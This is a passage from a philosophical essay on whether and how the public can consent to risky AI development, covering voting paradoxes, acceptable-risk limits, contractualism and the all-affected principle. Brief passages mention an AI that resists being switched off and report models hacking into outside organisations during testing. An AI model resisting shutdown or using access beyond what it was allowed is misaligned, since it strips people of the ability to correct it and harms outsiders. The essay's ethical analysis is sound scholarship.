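| First bloc | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second bloc | Yes | No | No |
| Third bloc | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The second bloc trusts the engineers but expects most of the gains to go to shareholders. The third bloc would welcome the new medicines but thinks the risk is far above 1%. Two-thirds of voters accept each premise, and together the premises imply that the company should proceed. Yet two-thirds of voters think it should not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

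A government will get permission if it holds a vote on each premise, but a refusal if it asks about the project as a whole. The refusal is the better guide to what people have authorised, since acting on the permission would impose a risk that two-thirds of them reject. But a government could get that permission innocently, by asking one citizens' assembly about the risk and another about the benefits, then combining their answers.

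A different problem appears when there are more than two options. Suppose the blocs are choosing whether to build superintelligence now, later or never.

- The first bloc ranks them now, later, never. It wants cures as soon as possible, and would rather have them late than not at all.
- The second ranks them later, never, now. It thinks that safety research needs another thirty years, and would give up the technology altogether before building it today.
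- The third ranks them never, now, later. It doesn't want superintelligence, but if somebody is going to build it, would prefer that to happen while computer chips are scarce. After a long pause, there might be enough chips for a sudden leap that nobody could control.

Two of the three blocs prefer now to later, two prefer later to never, and two prefer never to now. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. If the country votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. Never wins if the first vote is now against later, now wins if it is later against never, and later wins if it is never against now.

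The political scientist William Riker took paradoxes like this to show that the will of the people does not exist. Ingham (2013) notes that Riker's criticism would apply even if every voter had fully formed, rational opinions. But cycles may be less common than Riker's conclusion suggests. If every possible combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be probable in a large electorate, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

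### The median acceptable-risk limit

The problem disappears if people differ only in their acceptable-risk limit, which is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept for the expected benefits. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%. Aaronson reasons that many other things could wipe us out, and he would accept that much risk for the hope that AI saves us from them. Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk.

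Suppose the highest risks that five voters will accept are 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 10%. If they all agree that a project carries a 0.5% risk, it passes with three votes. If they agree that the risk is 1.5%, it gets only two votes and fails. Both results match the vote of the middle voter, whose limit is 1%.

She also wins if they vote on a legal ceiling for risk, as long as each voter likes a ceiling less the further it is from their own limit. Her 1% ceiling beats any lower one with the votes of the three boldest people, and any higher one with the votes of the three most cautious. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles when the options lie along a line and everyone's preferences have this shape. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every alternative.

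The median is also hard for extremists to shift. If the voter with the highest limit raised it from 10% to 50%, the average would rise from 2.6% to 10.6%, but the median would still be 1%.

People also disagree about how large the risk is. Suppose three blocs put it at 0.5%, 0.5% and 5%, and have limits of 1%, 0.1% and 1% respectively. The median estimate is below the median limit, which seems to favour going ahead, but only the first bloc thinks the risk is within its own limit, so the discursive dilemma arises again. Discussion might help. Deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue before voting, provide some evidence that it brings preferences closer to the shape Black described. But discussion alone would not tell anyone the probability of a catastrophe.

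Disagreement about probabilities can even make a unanimous vote misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. The citizens of two rival countries might likewise all vote for an AI race because each side expects to win it. Everyone would have agreed, but at least one side would have done so because it overestimated its chances.

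### What a majority may not authorise

Some decisions may be beyond the authority of any majority. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, argue that even a legitimate government has no moral authority to systematically violate its citizens' basic rights. A parliament that strips an ethnic minority of its civil rights acts illegitimately even if it follows every procedural rule.

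Locke supports a limit of this kind by arguing that people can't transfer a power they don't have. He thinks nobody has the right to destroy his own life or anyone else's, so lawmakers can't acquire a right to destroy their subjects. Yet he lets a sergeant order a soldier to stand in a breach where the soldier is almost sure to die, though not to hand over a penny of his own money. The order is lawful because the army needs obedience to protect the country. Locke therefore allows a government to expose people to death, but only if doing so serves their common preservation. An AI project meant to stop a plague might meet that requirement, but one meant to win market share would not.

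Unlike the persecution of a minority, extinction would also kill the majority. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, think that this makes voters unlikely to tolerate such dangers. But people who face the same chance of death can have different amounts to lose. A man of eighty with cancer may sensibly accept a risk that would be terrible for his granddaughter, who has seventy more years to lose and no vote. A majority could therefore still favour itself at the expense of people like her.

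### Decisions that nobody can take back

People who lose a vote have good reason to accept the result if they can try to reverse it. A defeated party can win the next election, and parliament can repeal a bad tax. But if a majority authorises an AI system that kills everyone, or that nobody can afterwards switch off, the losers never get another chance, and neither do winners who change their minds. Some therefore argue that democratic authority doesn't cover decisions that would make later correction impossible.

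Locke comes close to this view. He thought lawmakers hold their power in trust, that the people always keep the power to remove them, and that no society may surrender its preservation to "the absolute will and arbitrary dominion of another". He was thinking of tyrants, but the argument applies equally to a machine that resists being switched off.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the public comes to regret a ten-year pause, it can't bring back the people who died of curable diseases in the meantime. Cremer and Kemp discuss two philosophers who go further. Nick Bostrom thinks permanently giving up the chance to transform human nature might be an existential catastrophe, and Toby Ord has warned against a future in which people "completely renounce further technological progress". Ord thinks natural disasters would eventually drive humanity extinct without new technology. Cremer and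 Kemp have seen no convincing analysis showing that existing technology couldn't protect us, and they cite a best guess that the chance of natural extinction is at most 0.05% per century.

The reply is right that a pause can have victims, but so can most political decisions. A health minister who refuses to pay for a drug lets some patients die. Her decision still has democratic authority, because the surviving voters can replace her with someone who will pay for it. A pause in AI development likewise leaves an electorate that can end it. The exception is a pause that would remove that choice, for example by giving a hostile government time to build superintelligence and seize power permanently. Voters would then have to compare two threats to their ability to correct mistakes, and they could not decide between them on reversibility alone.

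### What an election authorises

Häggström thinks proper democratic consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and a well-informed electorate, and he says we have neither. Suppose a party wins 52 votes out of 100 by promising shorter hospital queues. Page 40 of its manifesto also promises faster AI development, which 12 of its voters support and everyone else opposes. If the party then announces that the country voted for faster AI, it is claiming public support for a policy that 88 of the 100 voters oppose.

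A government may still be entitled to act without voters' consent to the specific policy. Governments have to deal with wars and epidemics that no manifesto mentioned, so it would be strange to limit them to their campaign promises. An election gives the winners a right to decide a range of questions, whatever voters think about each one. The dispute is over whether that range includes risking everyone's lives, when most of the people at risk live in other countries and had no vote.

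An election less clearly authorises a government to leave the matter to companies. Locke argues that lawmakers cannot pass on their lawmaking power, because the people gave it only to them. If he is right, a parliament might be able to permit an AI project by law, but it could not let the company decide how much danger the public must bear.

Morrow and colleagues offer the most developed account of how an institution could stand in for consent. They consider tests of solar geoengineering large enough for researchers to distinguish the effects from normal variations in climate. Such a test would put so many particles into the atmosphere that it might disrupt rainfall for millions of people, and nobody could take part unless everyone did. An earlier paper by the same three authors adapted a principle from medical research to require that researchers first obtain the global public's consent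 in some appropriate form. Since unanimity is impossible, they now argue that legitimacy can play the role in collective decisions that consent plays in individual ones.

Morrow and colleagues take their standard of legitimacy from Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. An international body would need the continuing consent of democratic states, to which Morrow and colleagues would add the larger undemocratic ones, such as China. It would have to avoid serious injustice, keep to its stated mission and do more good than any feasible alternative. It would also have to explain its work in terms the public can understand, and outsiders would need ways to challenge and penalise it. Morrow and colleagues insist that even if the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to put benevolent experts in charge, the body would be illegitimate unless the public could monitor and sanction it.

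Wong thinks that this account relies on hypothetical or implied consent, and suspects that supporters of participatory democracy will find it inadequate. For instance, Jinnah, Nicholson and Flegal (2019) argue in *Toward Legitimate Governance of Solar Geoengineering Research* that public engagement is necessary for legitimacy, but not sufficient. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) take a less demanding view in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, arguing that democracy need not be deliberative to serve as a standard for governance. On either view, a legitimate institution substitutes for an objector's consent, but the objector still has not consented.

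Morrow and colleagues also limit their claim to experiments. They think deploying geoengineering may need stricter conditions because the consequences would be more serious and last longer. Testing and deployment are harder to separate with AI, since Anthropic's models hacked into three other organisations while the company was still testing them. If AI tests can affect outsiders in this way, developers should have to meet at least the standard designed for experiments.

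### Experts or the public

Cremer and Kemp think that the risks humanity takes must be chosen democratically. They argue that humanity's future belongs to everyone, while the people who study its possible end are a small and unusual group, clustered in a few elite universities and disproportionately funded by the very rich. A scholar who hopes to see humans colonise space may see catastrophe in a technological standstill that most people would be happy with.

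They also expect the public to make better decisions. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a less diverse one whose members are individually better. The Marquis de Condorcet made an older argument in his 1785 jury theorem, which applies to questions with a right answer. If each of 101 people has a 55% chance of being right, and they judge independently, a majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, that rises to more than 99.9%.

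But if each person has only a 45% chance of being right, those figures become the chances that the majority is wrong. Nobody has shown that ordinary voters do better than a coin toss at judging whether superintelligence is safe. Voters would also have to think independently, because a million people who follow the same three commentators are no more reliable than the commentators. Experts who read the same papers and work in the same few laboratories have a similar problem.

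Cremer and Kemp make a stronger case when they treat democracy as a safeguard against extreme plans. They note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to start wars, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. But elections don't protect people from a danger if the government has removed the decision from voters' control. Cremer and Kemp also describe how the United States, a democracy, gave its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

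The public would need to vote on the project itself, with the experts' risk estimate in front of them and the right to disbelieve it. Experts know more about the technology but have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. That is a reason to let experts estimate the risk and the public set the limit, but dividing the decision this way would bring back the problem with voting on premises. If the experts announced a risk of 0.5% and the public's median limit was 1%, the project would go ahead even if two-thirds of voters thought the experts were wrong.

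## Does it matter what people would agree to if asked?

The result of a real vote depends on who can vote, what the voters have heard and what each of them stands to gain. Many philosophers would rather know what people would agree to under fair conditions. This hypothetical consent should appeal to an AI company, because it doesn't give each of eight billion people a veto. But philosophers disagree about which conditions are fair, and whether a project passes can depend on which ones are chosen.

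### Three imagined agreements

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that a fair choice is one a self-interested person would make if she had an equal chance of being anyone. She might turn out to be Sam Altman or a farmer in Malawi. Because the odds are equal, she does best by choosing whatever produces the highest average well-being.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagines people choosing without knowing who they are. His "veil of ignorance" hides their class, their talents and their beliefs about how to live. But Rawls doesn't let them assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. He argues that they would therefore protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in. They would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

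T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has no veil of ignorance. People know who they are, and an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. As Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, people can reasonably object only on their own behalf, so they can't add their complaints together. They also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The broadcaster must rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as strong as his.

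Scanlon thought that Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, might agree to a principle because it is the best bet, even if it leaves a few people extremely badly off. He argued that those few have a reasonable complaint if an alternative would leave nobody in such a bad position. The legal scholar Barbara Fried quotes this early argument in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*

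### Would they take the gamble?

Suppose life now is worth 1 to each person. An AI project would raise this to *u* if it succeeds, but has a probability *p* of a catastrophe that reduces it to 0. Harsanyi's chooser expects (1 − *p*)*u*, so she accepts the project when (1 − *p*)*u* is greater than 1. If success would make life 25% better, she accepts any risk below 20%. If it would make life twice as good, she accepts any risk below 50%.

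A chooser who follows maximin looks only at the worst outcome, so she compares 0 with 1 and refuses, however large *u* and however small *p*. She would turn down a cure for every disease if it carried Häggström's 10⁻³⁰ risk. Harsanyi thought this rule was absurd. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a wonderful one in Chicago. Under maximin, she should stay in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash.

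Rawls partly answered this by recommending maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than their guaranteed minimum, and could otherwise face something intolerable. The first and third conditions fit AI rather well, but a woman whose guaranteed minimum is an early death from motor neurone disease would care a lot about gaining more. Rawls also designed his argument for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single technology goes beyond what he defended.

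Maximin's case against building AI also depends on the present being safe. If we already face a 1% risk of extinction from nuclear war or pandemics, the worst outcome is 0 whether or not we build AI, so maximin no longer gives a reason to refuse. The same risk barely changes the limit for Harsanyi's chooser, which rises from 20% to 20.8% when *u* is 1.25.

A weakness of relying on this chooser is that *u* is hard to estimate. In Harsanyi's theory, a *u* of 2 means that a person would be indifferent between the present and a coin toss between success and death. Scott Aaronson's 2% limit therefore implies a *u* of only about 1.02, which seems low for someone who hopes that AI might save the world. He may just dislike gambling with the world. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows for this by giving bad outcomes extra weight. For example, if a chooser squares the probability of success,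 her limit at a *u* of 1.25 falls from 20% to about 11%.

Scharding (2020) objects that contractualist limits on risk ignore differences in people's attitudes to risk, so whatever limit the theory sets, some people could reasonably reject it. Scharding's solution is to use the population's average attitude to risk. This takes real people's caution seriously, but a few extreme gamblers can shift the average more than they would the median.

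An average value for *u* can also hide who gains. Suppose success would give one person in ten a life worth 11 and everyone else a life worth 0.9. The average is 1.91, so Harsanyi's chooser accepts any risk up to about 48%. But nine people in ten, whose complaints Scanlon wanted to count, would be worse off even if nothing went wrong.

### Complaints before and after

Jones's case is easy because everyone knows who is suffering. When an activity only puts people at risk, contractualists disagree about how to weigh those people's complaints. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand, so if you face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, your complaint has a thousandth of the strength it would have if you were certain to die. Ex post contractualists look at how things will turn out, so if we can foresee that someone will die, that person has a full-strength complaint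 even though we don't yet know who it is.

Johann Frick, a leading ex ante contractualist, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child for certain, but would paralyse one of each child's legs. With the other, each child would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and would otherwise be unharmed. Most parents would choose the second for their own child, and the ex ante view supports that choice. But about 1,000 children would then die, and each would lose more than the use of a leg, so the ex post view favours partly paralysing all one million instead.

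*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) discusses a case that favours the ex post view. A hundred labourers are about to till a field containing a mine that will seriously injure one of them. Only you can remove it, but doing so would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. The ex ante view discounts each labourer's possible injury by its probability. Each has a 1% chance of a harm ten times worse than yours, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. The view therefore lets you leave the mine there, even though you know that somebody will step on it. Its critics say that not knowing who will be injured is no reason to discount the injury.

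Frick replies by imagining one child, Clara, choosing between the two vaccines. She would sensibly pick the risky one, and if she then died, she would have no complaint. Frick doubts that a child in the larger group could have a complaint just because someone else would have died if she hadn't. That other person is a different child in each possible future, so he thinks the critics are combining different people's complaints, which contractualism forbids.

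Some plans are in everyone's interest beforehand but still monstrous. Suppose a doctor holds a lottery among 100 paraplegic children, knowing that experiments on the ten losers will kill them and provide a cure for the other ninety. Frick rules this out by requiring each stage of a plan to be justifiable to each person when it happens, and nobody could justify the experiments to the ten losers. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, considers a principle that gives weight to which aims an action is in principle consistent with. An airline can fly planes while aiming to hurt nobody on the ground, but it is hard to see how the doctor could aim to leave those ten children unharmed. Under Frick's test, an AI company with hypothetical consent to a ten-year programme would still have to justify each new model, given what it knew by then.

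Korbinian Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, argues that a case from Joe Horton reveals a deeper problem with the ex ante view. You must decide whether a villain cuts off one man's hand or kills ten people picked at random from ten billion. Each of the ten billion faces only a one-in-a-billion risk, so the ex ante view implies that you should save the hand. Yet you know in advance that, whoever the ten turned out to be, you would then wish you had chosen otherwise. Frick can answer that the much greater loss of life provides a separate moral reason to save the ten. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could also appeal to such reasons, and that a theory that needs to do so too often isn't worth much on its own.

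The usual objection to the ex post view is that it forbids far too much. If enough people fly, part of a plane will eventually fall on somebody, and his injury outweighs any one passenger's holiday. Fried thinks that almost every principle fails this test, because somebody will turn out to be harmed by it. Rüger considers this the hardest objection to his own view. He answers that both views give absurd results because neither allows complaints to be added up, and that both need to allow at least some adding up.

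Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by counting the risk and the harm as separate complaints. If a game of Russian roulette ends in a shot, for example, the victim can object to the risk as well as to being shot. In Frick's case, a child who dies from the risky vaccine has suffered a worse harm, but a child who gets the other vaccine has faced a much higher risk. If risk has enough weight, the risky vaccine is the better choice. Most people want this answer, but it treats a near-certainty of paralysis as a serious complaint on top of the paralysis, which looks like counting one harm twice.

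### Who can expect to lose?

Fried objects to the ex ante view for a different reason. She argues that if risks are spread evenly and people don't know how things will turn out for them, each person will prefer whatever brings the greatest expected benefit overall. Contractualism then gives the same answers as adding up everyone's benefits and harms, which is the method it was meant to replace.

Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, replies that this happens only when everyone has similar prospects. He suspects that he would lose from fracking near his home, since he would bear some of the risk and have no drilling rights to sell. In that case he could reasonably refuse, even if the total gains exceeded the losses. But he worries that letting everyone who could expect to lose block a project would stop all energy production, which would make him worse off too.

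People also differ in what they can expect from AI. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A woman with motor neurone disease expects to live two more years without the project and 40 if it succeeds, so going ahead gives her an average of 36. A healthy student expects 60 more years without it and 63 if it succeeds, so going ahead lowers her average by 3.3 years, to 56.7. Under Morgan-Knapp's rule, the student could refuse.

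But contractualists also have to consider complaints against stopping. The woman would lose 34 expected years of life if the project stopped, ten times what the student would lose if it went ahead. If only the strongest individual complaint counts, hers prevails, even against the complaints of a billion students. Contractualism, which protects individuals from the majority, would then let one patient's interests decide whether to risk everyone's lives.

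Bastian Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, thinks it also matters where the uncertainty comes from. Someone killed by a vaccine through a random mutation was unlucky, but someone killed because they have a particular gene was doomed before the injection and has a full complaint, even if no doctor could have identified them. Steuwer illustrates this with a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for it. Pilots at an air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights with more bombs would have saved lives overall, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the base was right, because the plan would have doomed particular pilots.

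A 10% risk from AI may be more like the gene than the mutation. A finished system's goals may already determine whether it will kill us, in which case the 10% only describes our ignorance. But then either everyone is doomed or nobody is. Steuwer's argument for a full complaint depends on knowing that someone is doomed, and here we don't know that.

### When everyone dies together

Suppose two projects offer the same benefits, and each exposes all eight billion people to a 1% chance of death. In the first project, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, so about 80 million people will die, give or take a few tens of thousands, and the chance that nobody dies is practically zero. In the second, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both.

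| Way of judging | Which project is harder to justify? |
|---|---|
| Ex ante contractualism | Neither |
| Ex post contractualism, with complaints discounted by the chance that anyone will have them | Independent risks |
| Harsanyi's chooser, if she could only be someone alive today | Neither |
| Adding up well-being, including that of future people | Shared risk |
| Maximin | Neither: it rejects both |

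The ex post result is the surprising one, because it depends on whether the risk is shared. Somebody is certain to die if the risks are independent, and that person has a full complaint. But if the risk is shared, everyone has only a 1% chance of dying, so nobody has a stronger complaint than that risk justifies. Steuwer illustrates this with a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. He thinks this is a problem for ex post contractualists, who want to treat projects alike when the expected number of deaths is the same. They could do so by adding up the 40 million tiny complaints, but then they could hardly object to adding up the football fans' complaints against Jones's.

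Rüger accepts the result. He considers a choice between one person losing a leg and a one-in-a-million risk that a million people all die together, and concludes that an ex post contractualist should choose the risk. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* also rejects equal treatment, arguing that contractualists should give priority to complaints they know some actual person will have.

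This reasoning could permit an alarming level of risk from AI. Suppose that stopping a project means that at least one person will certainly die of a disease it would have cured, while continuing carries a 10% risk of extinction. The ex post view gives full weight to the complaint against stopping, because someone is certain to die, and a tenth of that weight to the complaint against continuing. It therefore allows the project to continue, even though it struggles to permit air travel. Rüger's argument from regret wouldn't help to stop the project either, since there is a 90% chance that everyone would be glad it had gone ahead.

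Most people would probably say that the shared risk is worse. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many think billions of deaths are only part of what would be terrible about extinction. An obvious further loss is all the people who would never be born, but contractualists can't easily appeal to them. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, report that Scanlon, Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns all deny that the absence of these future people makes extinction wrong. Finneron-Burns thinks extinction is wrong because of harm to people who already exist, such as their early deaths. Frick thinks that humanity itself is worth preserving, which is a reason to avoid extinction but isn't any particular person's complaint.

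*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes another view, that extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Someone who holds this view could still object to the deaths, but would have no extra reason to fear the shared risk.

People alive today may still have personal reasons to fear a shared risk more than independent ones. A mother who can accept her own death may find it unbearable that her children would die too, which strengthens her complaint about the shared risk. But independent risks would also hurt her. If she has 200 friends, relatives and colleagues, the chance that at least one of them dies under independent risks is about 87%. Nobody would have to mourn after an extinction, but few people would find that comforting.

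### Nobody left to compensate

Compensation is one way to make ordinary risks acceptable. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses his arm when part of a plane falls on him. The philosopher Rahul Kumar thinks that air travel can be justified to people like Jeb if airlines take proper care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. Endörfer agrees that Jeb should get full compensation, but doubts that ex ante contractualists can explain why. Before the accident, they discounted his complaint because the injury was unlikely, so they seem committed to discounting his payment too. If full compensation for a lost arm is £500,000, Jeb would get only 50p for a one-in-a-million risk of losing it.

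The ex post view can explain a full payment, but after extinction there would be nobody to pay and nobody to receive the money. If 80 million people died from independent risks, the survivors could at least support the families of the dead. Yunmeng Cai defends a principle that allows risks only with a guarantee that compensation will reasonably reduce the victims' harm. This principle would rule out imposing a risk of extinction.

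A company could instead pay people in advance, but if each person wanted £20,000 to accept a 1% chance of death, paying eight billion people would cost £160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The company could pay poor people less, since many of them would accept less, but they would do so mainly because they are poor. Cures and economic growth, which the company might offer as payment, would arrive only if the project succeeded, so they would compensate people only if the disaster didn't happen.

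### Does an imagined yes count?

Even if everyone would agree to a project under fair conditions, that doesn't mean they have agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls in 1973, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is a masterpiece. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday because you would have agreed to on Monday.

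Dworkin thought that imagined agreements could still draw attention to other reasons. If two poker players find that a card is missing, one may say that they would both have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand. She means that abandoning it is fair, and she could have argued for that without mentioning agreement. On this view, a company that claims people would consent to its project if asked should instead show that the project is fair.

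Cynthia Stark's "Hypothetical Consent and Justification" (2000) argues that hypothetical consent can help justify political principles, even though it can't create an obligation the way a promise does. This helps defend Rawls, who wanted to know which principles are just. It helps an AI company less, because a company can have a good argument for going ahead and still lack permission.

David Enoch's "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017) separates two things that people mean by autonomy. One is sovereignty, or having the final say over your own life. Hypothetical consent can't provide this, because someone else makes the decision. The other is living in a way that fits your deepest commitments. If an unconscious patient's religion forbids blood transfusions, it matters that she would have refused one.

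For the same reason, it could matter whether an AI project fits the commitments of the people who must live with the results. Finding out requires asking what a particular person would accept, given her own values. The hypothetical choosers in Harsanyi's and Rawls's theories don't know which values are theirs, so we can learn little from their agreement about whether she would feel at home in the world that AI creates.

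Steuwer thinks a guardian should give people's hypothetical consent no weight if she knows they would agree only because they lack information. In the vaccine case with the dangerous gene, the guardian knows that one person in her care would refuse if he knew about his gene. With AI, she doesn't know whether full information would make everybody refuse or nobody. Steuwer's argument therefore doesn't imply that she should reject the project, but she can't claim to know what fully informed people would say.

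Rüger discusses a proposal by Alec Walen, who thinks people can give up complaints in advance, as patients do when they agree to surgery. If a risk is in everyone's interest, Walen would treat everyone as having given up their complaints. This may be a fair way to run a vaccination programme, but it doesn't require the actual agreement by which a patient gives up her complaint.

### When people who could answer refuse

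Hypothetical consent has the most force when the person affected can't be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim because almost anyone would want to be saved. If the victim wakes up and refuses, the surgeon can no longer rely on what the victim would have said. Most of the people at risk from AI could be asked, so hypothetical consent has less force in their case.

A company can't treat a refusal as consent just because it expects people to change their minds once their mistakes are corrected. They may have confused a chatbot with a weapon, or believed a false report about a new model, but then the company can correct the mistake and ask again. A company with billions of pounds at stake is also a poor judge of which objections are confused.

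It could say instead that the refusal is unreasonable. Steuwer stresses that under contractualism an act must be justifiable to people, but they don't have to accept the justification. Someone who would deny the whole world a cure to avoid a trivial risk to himself may have no good complaint. That might justify overruling him, but, as with the arsonist, it wouldn't mean he had given permission.

The hardest case for the company is someone who understands everything and still says no. Suppose she believes the risk is 1% and success would make the average life 25% better. Harsanyi's chooser would accept, since the expected outcome is about 1.24 times as good as life now. She may refuse because she is happy as she is and has little use for what AI offers, or because she thinks no improvement justifies risking everyone. Fairer conditions wouldn't change either reason, because neither is a mistake.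 These are facts about her that Harsanyi's chooser doesn't have, and the company can learn them only by asking her.

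## Who is entitled to a say?

A company that has to ask people needs to know whom to ask. The best-known answer in democratic theory is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texas billionaire builds an enormous gun and fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some countries and gets worse in others. Officials in Texas are too libertarian to object, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. The countries that lose have no democratic way to object, so one of them sends soldiers. According to the principle, everyone in the world should have had a say, even if most Americans supported the gun.

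The same reasoning applies to frontier AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Delhi that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a few countries", Daily Maverick reported. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence at all, and want the "affected public" to shape the answer.

The principle that "what touches all similarly must be approved by all" goes back to a Roman law of 531 about guardians. If several guardians shared responsibility for one child, all of them had to agree before a court could end the arrangement, so each had a veto. Medieval courts couldn't wait indefinitely for someone who was away in the Holy Land, and the English jurist Bracton required them only to summon everyone concerned to a hearing. Modern versions of the principle are closer to Bracton's, since they offer people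 influence but no right to refuse.

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he also saw that it might extend voting rights across borders. When a friend in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them, Dahl wondered whether the friend had a point.

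### A vote cannot decide who votes

If Sidley got his referendum on AI, somebody would have to decide whether to hold it in California, in the United States or everywhere. Californians are about half of one per cent of humanity, so the choice could easily settle the result. Philosophers call the question of who should get a vote the boundary problem, and another vote wouldn't solve it, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that one.

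Northern Ireland is the standard example of a dispute over who should get a vote. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* explains that an old-style unionist thinks the whole United Kingdom should vote on the province's future, while an Irish nationalist thinks the kingdom's boundaries are illegitimate. Both can be committed democrats, and no referendum could settle their dispute.

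In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory has no solution to disputes over who should have a vote, since a group must exist before it can vote. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö agrees with Arrhenius that this is too pessimistic. A theory can specify who ought to have a vote even if no vote has settled the question. For example, we can call an election that excluded women undemocratic, whoever drew up the electoral roll.

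### Everyone, on everything

The all-affected principle is meant to determine who ought to have a vote, but applying it requires first deciding what counts as being affected. The blog post *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021) summarises an influential 2007 article of the same name by the philosopher Robert Goodin. Goodin thinks the obvious reading, which includes only the people a decision actually affects, is incoherent.

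Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains that if only the people affected by a decision's outcome may vote on it, nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the votes are counted. Suppose one option would change only Ann's life and the other would change only Ben's. If the first option wins, only Ann was entitled to vote, and if the second wins, only Ben was. The rule gives even odder results for risks. If a company builds a dangerous AI system and nothing goes wrong, the people it might have killed would never have had a right to be asked.

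Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. That gives a vote to both Ann and Ben, and also to people in other countries. A government that spends a dollar on roads could have spent it on vaccines for another country, so people in that country have an interest in that decision. Goodin accepts that almost every person on Earth should therefore ideally have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. He admits that this may be wildly impractical, and suggests looking for the closest feasible arrangement.

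Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to decide where to draw boundaries, but Goodin's version implies that ideally there are none. Goodin's version also gives little help in choosing a substitute for a world electorate. If all of humanity can't vote on something, a whole country isn't necessarily the next best electorate, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

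Giving votes to unaffected people can do harm too. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, and a million others can also vote on it. Goodin thinks this is harmless, since people with nothing at stake will vote randomly and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices, and opinions about how their neighbours should live, so the million would be able to impose their views on the thousand.

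These objections are serious for roads, and for many uses of AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should be able to deliberate about the objectives of systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place. If a university in Ohio uses such a system, its applicants have a claim to be heard, but the population of Indonesia probably doesn't. A risk of extinction is different because it affects everyone. Even Lagerspetz, a critic of the principle, accepts that a world government could properly decide a handful of very important global issues, and extinction risk seems as strong a candidate as any.

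A different objection is that being affected isn't always a grievance. A baker who opens a shop opposite another baker may put him out of business, but she doesn't owe him a vote on how she runs it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that arguments for global democracy don't make clear enough what is wrong with being affected. Lagerspetz thinks that only harms can create a right to participate. If he is right, someone may have no claim to vote on an AI project merely because she would miss out on a cure, but she does have one if the project might kill her.

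### Only the people a decision binds

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a government's decisions. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges's argument during the French Revolution that if women had the right to mount the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the Legislative Assembly.

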